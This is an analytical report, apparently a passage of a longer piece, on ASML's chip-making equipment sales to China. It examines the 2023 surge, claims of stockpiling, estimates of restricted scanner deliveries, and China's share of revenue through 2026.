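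The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that countries should set their own export rules and called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The Dutch parliament has written to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). On 4 December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten said his cabinet would also send a letter (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*, 2026).

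The Netherlands could avoid direct American control by tightening its own rules, much as it took over licensing of the 1970i and 1980i in 2024. The bill would let the Commerce Department lift its controls if the Dutch adopted equivalent ones. This time the Dutch would have to commit to refusing licences as well as requiring them, which would mean giving up the case-by-case judgement they have defended since 2023.

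## Did Chinese fabs stockpile it, and how much of ASML's revenue came from China?

Chinese chipmakers bought almost three times as much ASML equipment in 2023 as the company had forecast. They had ordered most of the machines before the Dutch announced their licence rule, although many reports described the purchases as stockpiling ahead of it. Probably no more than about a dozen of the machines were NXT:2000i or later models, and neither ASML's statements nor the press reports on the surge document the delivery of an NXT:2100i to a Chinese fab.

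### The 2023 surge

In January 2023, ASML expected its China sales to stay at about €2.2 billion that year (Shen, 2023, *Chinese imports of ASML lithography chip-making machines have surged*). They came to €6.4 billion (*EUV orders jump at ASML*, 2024).

Both figures appear to cover only machine sales. Shen describes the forecast as 14% of total revenue, but the results in ASML (2024) suggest otherwise. The company's sales in 2022 totalled €21.2 billion, including €15.4 billion from machines, and €2.2 billion is 14% of machine sales.

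China's share of ASML's system sales was 8% in the first quarter of 2023, 24% in the second and 46% in the third, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. Counterpoint Research put the share at 39% for the fourth quarter and 29% for the whole year. ASML sold about €2.4 billion of machines to China in the third quarter, more than it had expected to sell there all year.

Chinese customs data show the same rise. From January to July, China imported $2.58 billion worth of lithography machines from the Netherlands, nearly all of them ASML's, up 65% from a year earlier. It then imported 21 machines worth $672.5 million in October and 16 worth $762.7 million in November, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's imports of Dutch chip-making equipment surged tenfold in November*. TechNode (2023) gives the November total as $7.627 billion, but this is a decimal error.

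### When did the fabs order the machines?

On the January 2024 results call, transcribed in Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2023 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2024), Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, put the lead time for a scanner at 12 to 18 months. Jan-Peter Kleinhans, of the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, told reporters that it was around 18 months in 2023. By his reckoning, a machine that ASML shipped in the last quarter of 2023 was ordered in the second or third quarter of 2022.

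The Dutch government announced its plans in March 2023. Even with a 12-month wait, a fab that responded with a new order would have received its scanner in March 2024, more than two months after ASML expected to stop getting export licences. New orders therefore can't explain much of the surge, unless those buyers received scanners ahead of earlier customers.

ASML gave a different explanation at the time. Wennink said in October 2023 that Chinese customers had placed most of the orders for their 2023 shipments in 2022 (Insider Monkey's *ASML Holding N.V. (NASDAQ:ASML) Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023)). Worldwide demand had far exceeded what ASML could build over the previous two years, and the company had delivered well under half of what Chinese customers wanted. When customers elsewhere began postponing purchases, ASML could finally fill the Chinese orders. In July, Wennink had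 described the Chinese customers as "happy to take the machines that others don't want" (AllMind AI's *Q2 2023 ASML Holding NV Earnings Call Pre-Recorded* (2023)). Finance chief Roger Dassen said in an interview transcribed on Alpha Spread's *ASML Holding NV* page that some of the third-quarter shipments filled orders from 2021.

ASML had an interest in presenting the sales as ordinary business, but its order figures support the explanation. In 2022 it took €30.7 billion of orders and sold €15.4 billion of machines, so it entered 2023 with a large backlog. New orders fell to €20.0 billion in 2023. In the third quarter, when China's share of sales peaked, ASML took only €2.6 billion of orders from all its customers, barely more than the value of the machines it sold to China that quarter.

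Some reports confused orders with deliveries. For example, SCMP's *ASML chip-making equipment sales fall as China rushes to secure tools* ran a Bloomberg story under the claim that Chinese chipmakers had "boosted orders" to reach 46% of ASML's sales. The 46% is a share of that quarter's sales, so it can't show when the customers placed their orders.

Chinese fabs probably kept ordering, though. In October an analyst asked Wennink whether the heavy shipments had reduced China's share of the backlog, which had been around 20%. Wennink thought it was about the same (Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2023 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2023)). The backlog was then over €35 billion, so China's part would have been about €7 billion. If the share held steady while ASML was shipping so much to China, new Chinese orders must have replaced many of the old ones. Wennink's answer is too rough to estimate how many, and most of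 the newly ordered machines would have been due in 2024 or later.

### The case for stockpiling

Shen reported that JW Insights, a Chinese semiconductor consultancy, said Chinese firms had rushed to stockpile machines before the Dutch rule took effect. Sander Tordoir, an economist at the Centre for European Reform, attributed the rise in imports to a "buying spree" before "the drawbridge gets pulled up" (SCMP's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*).

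ASML's account establishes when the fabs placed their orders but not why, so it doesn't rule out stockpiling. A fab with an order in the queue could press for earlier delivery, or accept a machine before it had much use for it. For the restricted models, ASML and its customers both had good reason to finish shipments by the end of 2023. The fabs may also have ordered more than they needed in 2022 because they expected tighter rules. They already couldn't buy EUV machines, and the US had issued new chip export controls that October.

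In 2024, after the deadline, ASML's machine sales to China rose by about 40%, to €8.9 billion, though Wennink had doubted that the 2023 volume would repeat. The rise is harder to reconcile with a simple rush, because sales should have dropped if the fabs had mainly been bringing purchases forward.

Some of that could also have been stockpiling, since the fabs had reason to fear that the rules would spread to older scanners, as they did in September 2024. But they could only have stockpiled machines that ASML could still ship, which did not include the 2100i.

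The backlog therefore probably explains most of the volume in 2023. The deadline may have affected which machines ASML delivered first, but there is little direct evidence of this.

### How many restricted machines arrived?

SCMP noted that the average price of the imported machines rose sharply between October and November 2023, and took this as a sign that Chinese firms were still getting more advanced equipment. The November average was about $48 million (roughly €45 million), well below the €80–90 million that DutchNews.nl reported for the 2050i and 2100i, so the batch must have included many cheaper machines.

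We can learn little more from the average, because ASML's prices vary widely. ASML (2025) reports that it sold 125 immersion scanners in 2023 for €9.0 billion, an average of €72 million each. Dry scanners using the same 193 nm light averaged €24 million, and those using 248 nm light €12 million. Machines using i-line, an older type of light with a longer wavelength, averaged €5 million.

Very different batches of 16 machines would therefore fit the November total of about €713 million:

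| Possible batch | Total |
|---|---|
| 8 restricted scanners at €85 million and 8 i-line machines at €5 million | €720 million |
| 11 NXT:1980i scanners at €60 million and 5 scanners using 248 nm light at €12 million | €720 million |

The €60 million price for a 1980i is a guess, since ASML doesn't publish prices by model. But the example shows that November's imports could have included as many as eight NXT:2000i or later machines, or none. The average could have risen just because China received more immersion scanners and fewer dry ones than in October.

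ASML's own guidance gives a better estimate. In October 2023 an analyst asked what share of that year's shipments to China would fall under the restrictions due in January, and Wennink answered 10–15%. In January 2024 he confirmed the range and described it as a share of ASML's 2023 system revenue from China.

That revenue was €6.4 billion, so the affected machines were worth between €640 million and €960 million. At €80 million to €90 million each, that is roughly 7 to 12 machines.

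This range also includes the NXT:1970i and 1980i machines affected by the US rule, and ASML didn't give the split. If the older models made up half the value, about four to six machines would have been NXT:2000i or later.

The 2000i may also cost less than €80 million, which would raise the count. ASML's percentage is a rounded range based on revenue, which the company sometimes books the year after it ships a machine. The true number could be somewhat above 12, but only a large error would bring it to several dozen. By ASML's figures, 85–90% of its 2023 machine revenue from China came from equipment that the new restrictions did not affect.

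### Was any of them an NXT:2100i?

Chinese fabs may have stockpiled the 2100i, but there is no documented case. The licence that the Dutch government partially revoked covered both the 2050i and the 2100i, which suggests that at least one Chinese customer had ordered a 2100i. But ASML has not named any Chinese fab that received one, and the published customs totals don't list models.

The timing also made stockpiling difficult. With a lead time of 12 to 18 months, a fab that ordered a 2100i in October 2022, soon after the first one shipped, could have expected it between October 2023 and April 2024, and much of that period fell after the deadline. A fab could have received one sooner by ordering before the launch or taking over another customer's place in the queue, but a large stockpile of 2100i machines seems very unlikely.

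### China's share from 2023 to 2026

Press reports often mix China's share of ASML's net system sales, which cover only machines, with its share of total sales, which also include servicing and upgrades. China's share of total sales is lower, because ASML earns a lot from servicing and upgrading machines in other countries.

| Year | Machine sales to China | Share of all machine sales | Total sales to China | Share of total sales |
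|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €6.4 billion | 29% | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | €8.9 billion | 41% | €10.2 billion | 36% |
| 2025 | €8.1 billion | 33% | €9.5 billion | 29% |
| 2026 (expected) | no figure found | no figure found | about €9 billion | about 20% |

The total sales for 2023 to 2025 come from ASML's accounts. The machine sales for 2024 and 2025 are calculated from the shares in Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* (2026), which describes them as shares of units sold. They are more likely shares of sales value, which ASML normally uses for its regional figures.

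Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) lists China's share as 29% in 2023, 36% in 2024 and 33% in 2025, but the 2024 figure is a share of total sales and the other two are shares of machine sales. Mixing the two measures makes both the rise and the fall look smaller than they were.

China's share fell to 19% in the first quarter of 2026, from 36% in the previous quarter (Caixin Global's *ASML's China Sales Slump as Export Curbs Bite* (2026)). ASML's total first-quarter sales were €8.8 billion, so its machine sales to China were at most €1.7 billion, compared with a quarterly average of €2.0 billion in 2025.

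### Why did the share fall?

China's share dropped suddenly at the start of 2026. In the same quarter, South Korea's share rose from 22% to 45%, and Taiwan's from 13% to 23%. When ASML sells much more to other countries, China's share falls even if Chinese fabs buy as much as before. Caixin Global's headline suggests export controls as the cause, but they are unlikely to explain the drop because the Dutch rules on immersion scanners had all been in force for more than a year.

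Much of the growth elsewhere came from EUV machines, which China could not buy. ASML's EUV sales rose from €8.3 billion in 2024 to €11.6 billion in 2025. If machine sales to China had stayed at their 2024 level, China's share would still have fallen from 41% to about 36% in 2025. Lower sales to China account for the remaining drop to 33%.

Excluding EUV, China accounted for about 50% of ASML's machine sales in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. ASML's *Financial performance* reports that the company's DUV business in China was stronger than expected in 2025, while its mainstream business elsewhere remained weak.

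The same thing seems to be happening in 2026. ASML expects total sales of €44–45 billion (虎嗅网's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026)), and in October it still expected about 20% to come from China, Zhang reported. That would be about €9 billion, compared with €9.5 billion in 2025. China's share would fall by about nine percentage points, but its spending would fall by only around 6%. Even if spending stayed at €9.5 billion, the share would fall to about 21%. The press reports don't make clear whether ASML's 20% refers to machine sales alone. If it does, the decline in euros would be larger.

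ASML's expected revenue from China has also grown during the year. In January, ASML forecast total sales of €34–39 billion, which put China's expected 20% share at roughly €7.3 billion. The company has since raised its total sales forecast without lowering that share. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that Chinese demand remained strong and that new fabs would support it in 2027 and beyond.

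The export rules still limited what ASML could sell to China. ASML estimated that they covered machines worth €640–960 million in 2023, and it might have sold more of these in later years without the rules. The rules also kept Chinese fabs from buying the EUV machines that are driving ASML's growth elsewhere. But Chinese fabs bought so many unrestricted machines that the lost sales are hard to see in ASML's totals. The rules may even have increased those purchases, if fabs bought older scanners as substitutes or feared losing access to them too.

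ASML has repeatedly underestimated Chinese demand. Its 2023 forecast was too low by almost two-thirds, and in July 2025 it expected China to provide around 25% of that year's revenue, well below the eventual share on either measure. The 20% forecast for 2026 could also be too low, but there is less room for error because ASML had already made about two-thirds of the year's expected sales by the end of September.
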